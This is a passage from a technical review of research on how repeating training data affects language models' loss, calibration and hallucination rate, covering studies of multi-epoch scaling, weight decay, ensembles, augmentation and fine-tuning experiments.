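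Developers also consider held-out loss when choosing how much data to repeat. Before training Beam, its developers tested possible data mixes on smaller models. These models trained on fewer tokens, so they would have seen hardly any text twice if they had used the full dataset. The developers therefore shrank the dataset in proportion to the number of training tokens, which kept the number of passes through each source about the same as in the final run. Harmful repetition in a mix would then have raised the small models' validation loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models to this kind of attention to held-out loss, which does not require a single pass through the data.

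### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

The claim that language models are well calibrated became widely known through two publications about models that are now several generations old. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared the probability of the answer token with how often the answer was correct on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It found that large base models were well calibrated if the prompt contained a few solved examples.

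OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) includes a reliability diagram for part of the exam benchmark MMLU. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal. After post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, the model was clearly less well calibrated on the same questions.

Neither result says much about repetition, and OpenAI did not disclose what data GPT-4 had trained on or how often it had seen them.

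### Calibration during pretraining

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, followed calibration over the course of pretraining. They used Pythia, a set of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The models had trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text. Zhu and colleagues tested them on three tasks:

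- predicting the token at a random position in held-out text from the Pile
- predicting the first token of a name or other entity in text from Wikipedia
- answering MMLU questions after five solved examples.

To study changes during training, they selected checkpoints of the model with 1.4 billion parameters, from step 256 to the last one at step 143,000. On held-out text, ECE fell very early and then stayed low, while accuracy kept improving. The model was therefore well calibrated long before it had learned most of what it would eventually learn, as the theory of Błasiok and colleagues allows. Unlike the overconfident image classifiers, it did not lose its calibration as its accuracy improved. (Zhu and colleagues call 1,000 training steps an epoch, but this is only a small part of one pass through the Pile.)

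The final ECE on held-out text was below 0.1 for every model size. This limit is not very strict, because most of the networks that Guo and colleagues considered miscalibrated had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.10, so the shape of the curve is better evidence.

The MMLU results are harder to interpret. ECE fell for most of training but rose at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting, but only as a hypothesis, since there are no later checkpoints to test it. If the model had started to overfit its training data in general, one would expect ECE on held-out text to rise at the same time, but it did not. The model's MMLU accuracy was also only slightly better than guessing. A model that guesses among four options is calibrated if its confidence is about 25%, so even a small increase in confidence without an increase in accuracy raises its ECE.

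ECE also fell during pretraining in a much more controlled setting. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained small models on artificial text generated from formal grammars. Their ECE on test data fell whether or not the training texts came with labels describing their source.

### How much does recalibration help?

A more sensitive test is to adjust a model's probabilities after training and measure how much its log loss falls. This is the same idea as temperature scaling. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for 24 public language models, with adjustments to the whole distribution over next tokens. The table shows some of the results.

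| Model | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.0004% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.017% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.044% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.019% |
| DataDecide, 1.3 billion, trained on web text from C4 | 0.007% |

The largest Pythia model had the greatest reduction of all 24. By comparison, temperature scaling reduced the log loss of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 by about 30%.

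The two percentages are not directly comparable, because much of a language model's loss is irreducible. Several words can often follow the same text, whereas the class of a picture is usually clear. But even if 90% of the 12-billion-parameter model's loss were irreducible, recalibration would have removed less than 0.5% of the reducible loss. The reductions are only minimum estimates of miscalibration, but they make general overconfidence very unlikely, because it is one of the easiest errors for recalibration to correct.

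An average over all tokens can still hide errors on a small part of the text. If a model were overconfident by 20 percentage points on 1% of tokens and perfectly calibrated on the rest, its overall ECE would be at most 0.002. Overconfidence limited to the topics of a few heavily repeated sources might therefore go unnoticed.

### The same model can be calibrated with one prompt and not another

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven sets of questions, on subjects such as common sense, logic and the sentiment of film reviews. Some prompts contained only the question, and others also contained five solved examples. The base models had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) with examples. The reduction was greatest for the large models,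 which were then the best calibrated.

The reason is that a base model continues a text and does not necessarily answer with a letter. He and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a product:

P(answer) = P(answer, given that the reply starts with a letter) × P(the reply starts with a letter)

Suppose a model gives only 40% of its probability to replies that start with one of the answer letters, and 70% of that goes to B. The probability of B is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If the model is right on 70% of such questions, it looks severely underconfident, although its choice among the options is perfectly calibrated. Five examples show the model that it should reply with a letter, so the total probability of the letters rises close to 1 and the measured confidence close to 0.7.

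He and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the answer format from "A" to "(A)" and measuring the probability of the letter after the opening bracket, which already indicates that a letter will follow. As expected, prompts with and without examples then gave much more similar results.

The weights and training history are the same with both prompts, so repetition cannot explain the difference in ECE. Repetition should also cause error in the opposite direction. A single pass therefore does not guarantee calibration on a particular test. Comparisons between models need to use the same kind of prompt, because a difference in format could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

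### Calibration over meanings

To measure calibration when a model answers in its own words, Nakkiran and colleagues asked it each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning. The model's answer is the most common meaning, and its confidence is the share of replies with that meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies name Paris, for example, the answer is Paris and the confidence is 70%.

They tested base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematical problems and two sets of factual questions. They ran more than 650 evaluations, using three styles of answer. Almost all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or phrase or in a complete sentence. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. Zhu and colleagues and He and colleagues found that larger models tended to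 be better calibrated, but both groups measured the probabilities of single tokens, which also depend on how well a model handles the format of the test.

The base models lost their calibration and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematical problems. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but too many of the other replies disagreed with it. Confidence here is the share of replies that agree, so if 30 of 50 replies give the same answer, confidence is only 60%, even if the majority is right nearly every time.

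Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this from their theory. Training lowers the log loss one token at a time. To correct its confidence in an answer, a model must adjust the probabilities from the first token on, so it must be able to estimate from the start how likely it is to give each answer. This is easy for a short factual answer, but for a long calculation the model usually can't make that estimate until it has done the calculation.

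They tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles. They trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted the distribution well and higher where it did not.

The theory also requires that the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has correctly learned how often people repeat a misconception may give that false answer a high probability. Training on more fresh text of the same kind would not correct this.

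### Post-training can undo the calibration

Post-training often makes a base model less well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model was well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned on example conversations with log loss. A third version was also trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO), and its calibration was much worse. A study by He and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU. Confidence hardly changed after fine-tuning on example conversations but rose sharply after DPO.

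DPO does not reward a model for giving the true probabilities, so this overconfidence has a different cause from the image classifiers' overconfidence. A poorly calibrated chatbot may have developed from a well-calibrated base model, so evidence about pretraining has to come from base models.

### A missing comparison

These measurements do not separate the effect of a single pass from the effects of a large dataset, a particular architecture or careful monitoring of held-out loss. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers seldom publish details of their training, so we don't know how many times most of the models in their experiments were trained on each document. If developers repeated the data about as much as for Beam or Olmo 3, the models' good calibration shows that a strict single pass is unnecessary for it, but if they repeated the data less, the effect of more repetition remains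 unknown.

Pythia comes closer to a controlled comparison, because its developers trained each size of model on both the original Pile and a version with near-duplicates removed. The deduplicated version had 207 billion tokens, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). This was too few for the planned number of training steps, so the models went through about half of the deduplicated documents a second time. The documents were packed differently for the second pass, so the training sequences were not necessarily identical.

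Both versions therefore saw repeated text, so comparing them does not cleanly compare one pass with two. The standard models saw near-duplicates within their single pass, and the deduplicated models saw many documents again at the end. *Pythia* (2023) graphs benchmark results during training for both versions and marks where the second epoch began, but the graphs do not show calibration. Zhu and colleagues appear to have used only the standard models, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two versions' calibration.

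The published checkpoints would make it possible to test whether a second pass causes overconfidence. If it does, ECE on new text should start to rise in the deduplicated models about two thirds of the way through training, but not at that point in the standard ones. Any effect would probably be small, since the models were trained on each document at most twice.

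## How does repeated data change a language model's loss?

Training a language model on the same text a few times lowers its loss on new text almost as much as training on fresh text would. With many more passes, the loss on new text reaches a minimum and then rises, while the training loss keeps falling. Larger models trained on the same data reach this minimum earlier, and strong regularisation can lower the minimum loss.

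Developers have a growing reason to repeat data, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) forecasts that training datasets will match the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The forecast already assumes that repetition can make the stock worth three to five times its actual size.

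### Early estimates of how much repetition is harmless

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% were copies of a small subset. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the subset was 0.1% of the data and occurred about 100 times, which raised its test loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Far fewer or far more repetitions raised the loss much less. The model did worst when its loss on the repeated subset approached zero, and Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the subset then uses much of the model's capacity. A subset repeated more often is smaller, so memorising it would take less capacity.

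Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, repeated the whole dataset instead. They trained T5 models, which learn to fill in missing pieces of text, on 34 billion tokens once, 537 million tokens 64 times or 134 million tokens 256 times. Performance fell with repetition, and it fell more for larger models. But repeating the 537 million tokens 256 times with larger batches did not make the model deteriorate, so the number of repetitions alone did not determine the damage.

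The most optimistic estimate came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a validation loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. They summarised their results in a formula for how many fresh tokens the repeated data are worth:

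effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of epochs. Four epochs are worth as much as 3.7U fresh tokens and 16 epochs as much as 10.5U, but no amount of repetition is worth more than 16U. According to this formula, further epochs may become useless but never do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that this was wrong for extreme repetition. In some of their runs, including those with 44 epochs, the loss rose midway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss.

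### Validation loss falls and then rises

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) measured this rise in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*. They trained a model with 85 million parameters, without weight decay, on datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text from FineWeb. Validation loss fell and then rose, reaching its minimum after about 14 epochs on the smallest dataset and about 9 on the largest. The model still took over six times as many updates to reach the minimum on the largest dataset, because each epoch was ten times as long.

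They also varied the size of the model while keeping the dataset at 100 million tokens. The best number of epochs fell from 21 for the smallest model (11 million parameters) to 6 for the largest (680 million). Larger models still tended to reach a lower minimum loss. An early rise in loss is therefore a reason to stop training sooner, but not necessarily to choose a smaller model.

Repeated data thus harms language models much less than it harmed the click models that collapsed at the second epoch. But log loss combines miscalibration with lost information, so a U-shaped loss curve is not enough to tell which of the two increased after the minimum. The language model may have become overconfident, like the image classifiers, or worse at telling the possible answers apart, like the click model trained on film ratings.

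### Correlations between passes

Yang and colleagues explain the rise with a theory of a much simpler model, which predicts with a weighted sum of random features of the input. The model trains on squared error and goes through the same batches in the same order in every epoch.

The theory uses correlations, which measure how closely the model's errors at two moments in training are related, and responses, which measure how much a small disturbance at one update changes the model's errors at a later one. From the second epoch on, the weights already depend on each batch, so Aitchison's argument for single-pass training no longer applies. The equations therefore connect each use of a batch with all earlier uses of it.

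These connections accumulate from epoch to epoch, and the training loss falls further below the test loss. The theory gives the size of this effect, and its predicted loss curves closely matched simulations of the simple model. For language models, Yang and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement, because the theory leaves out how a network learns its own features and how modern optimisers work.

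### The value and cost of a repeated token

In the main experiment of *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. They compared each multi-epoch run with single-epoch runs of the same model. Suppose two epochs on 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch on 1.9 billion. The second epoch then lowers the loss as much as 0.9 billion fresh tokens would, so each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

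In their experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens then fell with every further epoch. It reached one half after about four or five epochs when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten epochs when it trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

They also measured how much higher the loss was than after training on the same number of tokens without repeats. They give this excess in bits per byte, which is log loss with base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes:

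excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N / U

Here N is the number of parameters, U is again the number of distinct tokens, and R is again the number of epochs. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total. With four epochs, it sees 5 distinct tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 = 0.6 and the excess loss is about 0.01. With 16 epochs, it sees only 1.25 distinct tokens per parameter, so z is 12 and the excess loss is about 0.29.

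The formula helps reconcile the earlier results. Muennighoff and colleagues found four epochs almost harmless at a low z. Xue and colleagues gave larger models the same data as smaller ones, so z rose with model size. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a tiny subset many times, so z was very high for that subset.

Chai and Xiong confirmed the role of model size in separate experiments. When they trained every model on 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they instead increased the web data in proportion to model size, the best number stayed at about 4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

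Chai and Xiong's results imply that a given model can go through a larger dataset more times before its loss rises, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the best number of epochs fell slightly as the dataset grew. The training schedules may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and read the minimum loss from a single run, while Chai and Xiong used a separate run for each number of epochs and lowered the learning rate towards the end of each run. Chai and Xiong warn that checkpoints from the middle of a run can give a misleading ranking.

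The way developers arrange the repeats also matters:

- **Order.** Repeating each part of the data many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset in each epoch. It also almost removed the difference between the loss on training text and on new text, so a small generalization gap does not guarantee a good model.
- **Concentration.** With the same total number of repeats, the loss was slightly higher when fewer examples accounted for them.
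- **Type of text.** Models trained only on code deteriorated more than models trained on prose. After 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen at all.

The last result matters in practice because the developers of Beam and Olmo 3 repeated code more often than ordinary web pages.

All these models are far smaller than Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. Beam also had about 27 distinct training tokens per parameter, whereas the 85-million-parameter model of Yang and colleagues had at most about 1.2. If the formula held at Beam's scale, an average of 1.73 epochs would raise the loss by only about 0.0004 bits per byte, too little for Chai and Xiong to have measured reliably. This is a very long extrapolation, and Beam's developers repeated some sources more than the average. But it suggests that the U-shaped curves show what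 happens when text is far scarcer than it was for Beam.

### Mixture-of-experts models overfit more

Beam also differs from these models in architecture. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active, and in a dense model all parameters are active for every token.

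Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared dense and mixture-of-experts models at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. All models trained on 20 tokens per active parameter, counting repeats, but the number of distinct tokens varied. At the smallest size, the loss of dense models hardly changed up to 8 repetitions, while the loss of mixture-of-experts models began to rise at 4. The mixture-of-experts models had lower loss than the dense ones when trained on fresh data, but higher loss at 32 repetitions.

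The damage depended mainly on total rather than active parameters. Xue and colleagues had seen signs of this when a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with similar total parameters overfitted in almost the same way, although the mixture-of-experts model used only a third of the computation. The total parameter count is therefore probably the better choice for N in the formula for excess loss, and the calculation for Beam uses it.

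Jha and colleagues suspected that the router makes overfitting worse. Its assignment of tokens to experts became fixed early in training, so each expert processed the same small share of the data repeatedly. Removing a single expert also did more harm after heavy repetition, which suggests that the experts had become more specialised. But dropout greatly reduced the overfitting without making the assignments less fixed. The researchers concluded that what the experts learn matters more than the routing.

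When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated academic papers with unrepeated web text, a larger share of web text reduced the damage that repetition did to the model's loss on academic text. They found no such benefit for code, perhaps because web text resembles code less than it resembles academic papers.

### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when data are limited but computing power is not. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the validation loss. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

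They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Strong weight decay therefore made large models useful, but too much repetition was still harmful, and the best number of epochs was only 8 to 16.

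At each update, this form of weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 3.2, a weight that training no longer reinforced would halve in about 220 updates, compared with about 6,900 at the usual coefficient of 0.1. General patterns of language occur in almost every batch and keep reinforcing the weights that represent them, while the details of one document appear only once per epoch. This may be why strong weight decay removes memorised details more than general knowledge.

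Other experiments confirm that the usual weight decay is too weak for repeated data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting term to the standard formula that predicts loss from model size and data, and reports that a weight decay of 1.0 shrinks this term by about 70%. According to the formula in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026), the best weight decay rises by about 58% when the number of epochs doubles and by 32% when the model doubles in size, and falls by 45% when the amount of distinct data doubles.

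Jha and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay made almost no difference. But they tried only values from 0.05 to 0.4, which are all below the lowest optimal value that Kim and colleagues found. The results are therefore compatible, but they don't show whether much stronger weight decay would help mixture-of-experts models. The minimum that Yang and colleagues found after 9 to 14 epochs and the constants in Chai and Xiong's formula are both specific to training without weight decay.

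### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines models trained separately on the same data, with different starting weights or a different order of examples. Kim and colleagues averaged the members' logits and converted the result into probabilities. The table gives their estimates of the lowest loss, in natural-log units per token, that each method can reach with 200 million distinct tokens.

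| Method | Lowest estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger single model | 3.43 |
| Ever more models with 300 million parameters each | 3.27 |
| Ever more models of ever larger size | 3.17 |

Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 2.4% to 4.2%. The usual method would need about five times as much data to reach 3.17. The last three figures are extrapolations to unlimited computing power. The gain does not depend on them, because an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the usual method trained on 3.75 times as much data.

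The theory of Yang and colleagues explains why averaging helps most late in training. For E models trained on the same data, the expected squared error is

ensemble error = shared error + (single-model error − shared error) / E

The shared error is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. If a single model has an error of 1.0 and the shared error is 0.4, an ensemble of four has an error of 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55. In the solved case, which has as many parameters as training examples and no label noise, the single-model error keeps growing late in training while the shared error stays bounded. The late growth therefore comes from errors that differ between models, which averaging cancels.

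Their language models behaved similarly. The part of the loss that averaging could remove was nearly constant for the first 1,000 updates and then grew about tenfold by epoch 40. On 100 million tokens, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model that was twice as wide and needed the same computation. Ensembles also reached their minimum loss later. The best number of epochs for four models is about 1.45 times that for one, according to the fitted trend.

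Kim and colleagues likewise found that members of a large ensemble should train for about twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay. Each member is then more overfitted, but the members make different errors, which largely cancel when their logits are averaged. Averaging also tends to lower confidence where the members disagree, so some of the gain may come from better calibration rather than from better identifying the next token, though the loss alone isn't enough to tell how much.

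Baron and colleagues combined ensembles with their rules for weight decay. On 100 million tokens, an earlier method with fixed weight decay reached a minimum loss of 3.35, after which more computation raised the loss. The new method reached 3.27 with the same amount of computation and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, since every member must process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained one new model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size.

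### Changing the text at each pass

Augmentation, which makes it harder for image classifiers to memorise pictures, also works on text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs or more. They randomly altered the training text but tested the model on unaltered text.

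| Change during training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict one of the next five tokens, usually the first | 3.870 | 60 |
| Move the middle of some passages to the end | 3.947 | 16 |

The best combination used a low rate of random replacement, reversed sequences and the prediction of later tokens, and reached a loss of 3.805. Most of the changes both lowered the minimum loss and delayed it. Memorising a continuation helps less when the context differs at each pass, so the model has to rely more on patterns that remain after the changes. Moving the middle of a passage to the end also lowered the minimum, but the loss then rose steeply and was higher than that of ordinary training by epoch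 40. Chen and colleagues think this format is too different from ordinary text.

Chai and Xiong varied how words were divided into tokens, so that the same text produced different token sequences in different epochs. This raised the loss slightly for up to four epochs but lowered it by 0.154 bits per byte after 16. Xue and colleagues found that dropout, which varies the network rather than the text, was the only common form of regularisation that clearly helped. Jha and colleagues found that dropout helped under heavy repetition but hurt when there was little repetition.

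Diffusion language models have this kind of variation built in. They learn to restore hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and a different random selection is hidden each time. In earlier experiments, they handled repeated data much better than ordinary models, which predict text from left to right. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage would persist under proper regularisation, using models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million distinct tokens.

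| Model | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Most of the advantage came from weak regularisation of the left-to-right model. The diffusion model's figure in the last column is an upper limit on its true log loss, so the diffusion model is not necessarily worse there.

Xu and colleagues then gave the left-to-right model a second training task, predicting the next token from partly hidden text. With strong weight decay already in use, this lowered the loss by only 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that the improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of just 0.033, so stronger weight decay would probably have achieved some of their much larger gains.

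Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, studied which tokens cause the rise in loss when data is repeated. They continued pretraining existing models on a mathematical dataset of 100 million tokens, mixed with general text. After many epochs, the loss was still close to zero on the most predictable half of the validation tokens, but on the least predictable quarter it had fallen at first and then risen markedly. They then tried hiding tokens from the input, mainly predictable ones, and doing so more often later in training. This delayed the rise in loss more than ordinary weight decay did.

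Growing overconfidence would raise the loss on unpredictable tokens, because a confident prediction is most likely to be wrong where several continuations are possible. But a model that had lost some of its general knowledge of mathematics would probably also do worse on those tokens first.

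## How does repeated data change a language model's calibration?

The few experiments on this question involve fine-tuning. In the most direct one, repeated training worsened a language model's calibration, especially when most of the facts in the dataset appeared only once. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent measurement for pretraining. Pretraining on repeated data can raise the loss on new text while benchmark scores keep improving. Growing overconfidence would produce this pattern, but the evidence is indirect.

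### Fine-tuning for one, three or five epochs

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to propose new materials. Each question gives the chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of the crystal structure without revealing its composition. The model has to give the exact formula. The training materials come from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 snapshot.

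A chemical system is a set of elements. Hydrogen and oxygen, for example, form a system that includes both water and hydrogen peroxide. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a chemical system as a monofact if it appeared in exactly one training example. They built datasets in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0% to 100%.

The model first trained for one epoch on 10,000 examples that gave only the formula, and then on 4,000 others that also included written reasoning. This second stage lasted one epoch in the main experiments, but the researchers extended it to three or five epochs to test the effect of repetition.

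After one epoch, ECE on the test materials was nearly the same for every share of monofacts. After three or five epochs, it rose with that share, and the trend was statistically significant (p < 0.0001 in both cases). Repetition therefore harmed calibration most when the dataset was largely monofacts.

This resembles the click models, in which rare IDs caused most of the overfitting. A chemical system that appears several times can come with several formulas, so training can teach the model to spread its probability among them. If the system appears only once, every further pass pairs it with the same formula. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

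The extra epochs also changed how many materials the model found. After one epoch, the model named 21.3% of the test materials at least once in 16 attempts when the training data had no monofacts, and 27.8% when it had only monofacts. After three or five epochs, this share had risen for datasets with few monofacts and fallen for those with many, so it was roughly the same for all datasets.

### Estimating ECE from 16 answers

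Uzunoglu and colleagues estimated the probability of each formula by repeated sampling, as Nakkiran and colleagues did for answers in words, but with 16 answers per question instead of 50. A formula that appeared in 4 of the 16 had an estimated probability of 0.25. They then computed ECE with ten bins.

These estimates are coarse. A formula with a true probability of 0.25 will often appear between two and six times in 16 answers, giving estimates of 0.13 to 0.38. The method also overstates the probability of rare answers that appear in the sample. If the model gives a formula 1% of the time, the formula will either be missing from the sample or have an estimated probability of at least 1/16, or 6.25%. This matters because the answers can vary a lot. When the question gave only the chemical system, 16 answers from a model trained for one epoch contained 13.7 different formulas on average.

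These errors probably don't explain the effect of repetition. More training on the same examples usually makes a model's answers more alike, which would reduce the bias from rare answers. The ECE values alone don't show whether the model became overconfident or underconfident, but overconfidence is much more likely after repeated training.

The experiment also differs from pretraining. The model had already gone through post-training, so it may not have been well calibrated at the start. The test materials were unlike the training materials, and 72% of the test materials belonged to chemical systems absent from the training data. This mismatch can cause miscalibration by itself. It can't fully explain the differences between one, three and five epochs, because all the models answered the same questions, but it may have made those differences larger.

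Finally, training for five epochs involves five times as many updates as training for one. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not include a run on 20,000 fresh examples, which would have separated the effect of repetition from that of longer training.

### Why calibrated models hallucinate

Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the share of monofacts because of a theorem about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which no general rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact and no false statements. They also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

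Suppose that 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. A result of the statistician I. J. Good implies that about 20% of the facts in future documents will be new. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. That data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and nearly all are false, so about 20% of the model's statements will be hallucinations.

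In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by n. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. If there are also a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model with a monofact rate of 20% must hallucinate at least 19% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum falls to about 4%.

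Miscalibration makes a lower hallucination rate possible but does not guarantee it, because a model can also be miscalibrated by inventing too much. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound implies two separate things about calibrated models: some hallucination is unavoidable, and its rate is close to the share of facts missing from the training data. Under weaker assumptions about the unseen facts, the bound gives no information when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

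Copying the whole dataset does not lower the monofact rate as the theorem defines it. A fact that appears in five independent documents is probably common, so it is likely to appear in future documents. Five copies of one document are not evidence that its facts are common. This is why Uzunoglu and colleagues counted monofacts before repeating the data.

### A different kind of calibration

Kalai and Vempala's miscalibration compares the probability that the model generates a statement unprompted to how often that statement occurs in real text, whereas ECE compares confidence to accuracy. To compute miscalibration, one groups statements that the model generates with similar probability, averages their true frequencies within each group, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and the model's probabilities.

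Suppose there are only four possible statements. A and B are true and each make up half of real text, while C and D are false and never occur. The table compares a model that generates all four equally often with one that always generates A. In the last column, a model's confidence in a statement is its probability of generating that statement.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Kalai–Vempala miscalibration | ECE |
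|---|---|---|---|
| Each statement 25% of the time | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always A | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated by Kalai and Vempala's definition because the four statements have an average frequency of 25% in real text. The second never generates a false statement, but it generates A twice as often as it should and B not at all. ECE ranks the second model as better calibrated than the first.

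The theorem therefore does not predict how ECE should change with repetition. Uzunoglu and colleagues derived similar bounds for discoveries, which they define as true statements absent from the training data. These bounds use Kalai and Vempala's type of miscalibration, but the experiment measures ECE on answers to questions. When calibration error rose with the number of monofacts, adding monofacts stopped producing more discoveries. This result agrees with the theory but doesn't test the bounds exactly.

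### Repeating a few examples on purpose

A developer might deliberately introduce miscalibration if it permits fewer hallucinations. Miao and Kearns (2025) did this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by repeating a small part of the training data. They fine-tuned language models on 10,000 invented biographies with seven details each, including name, birth date, hometown and employer. They then had the models write biographies without a prompt and checked whether the details were correct.

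In the best-known result, Miao and Kearns trained T5-small on data with a monofact rate of about 28%. Two thirds of the way through training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

Miao and Kearns also asked the models to complete sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is". The error rate dipped slightly after the change and then settled at about its previous level. Without the repeated examples, it would have kept falling slowly. Better knowledge therefore does not explain the reduction in hallucinations. They attribute the reduction to overconfidence in the repeated facts, which the model generates more often in place of uncertain statements. They warn that the model may become biased towards those facts.

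Repeating examples late in training had opposite effects in the two architectures. In the two T5 models, which have separate parts for processing input and generating output, late repetition reduced hallucinations, and early repetition did not change the final rate. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Most current language models are built more like GPT-2, so the 40% reduction is not a good guide to how much repetition would reduce their hallucinations.

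### Repeating everything leaves counts unchanged

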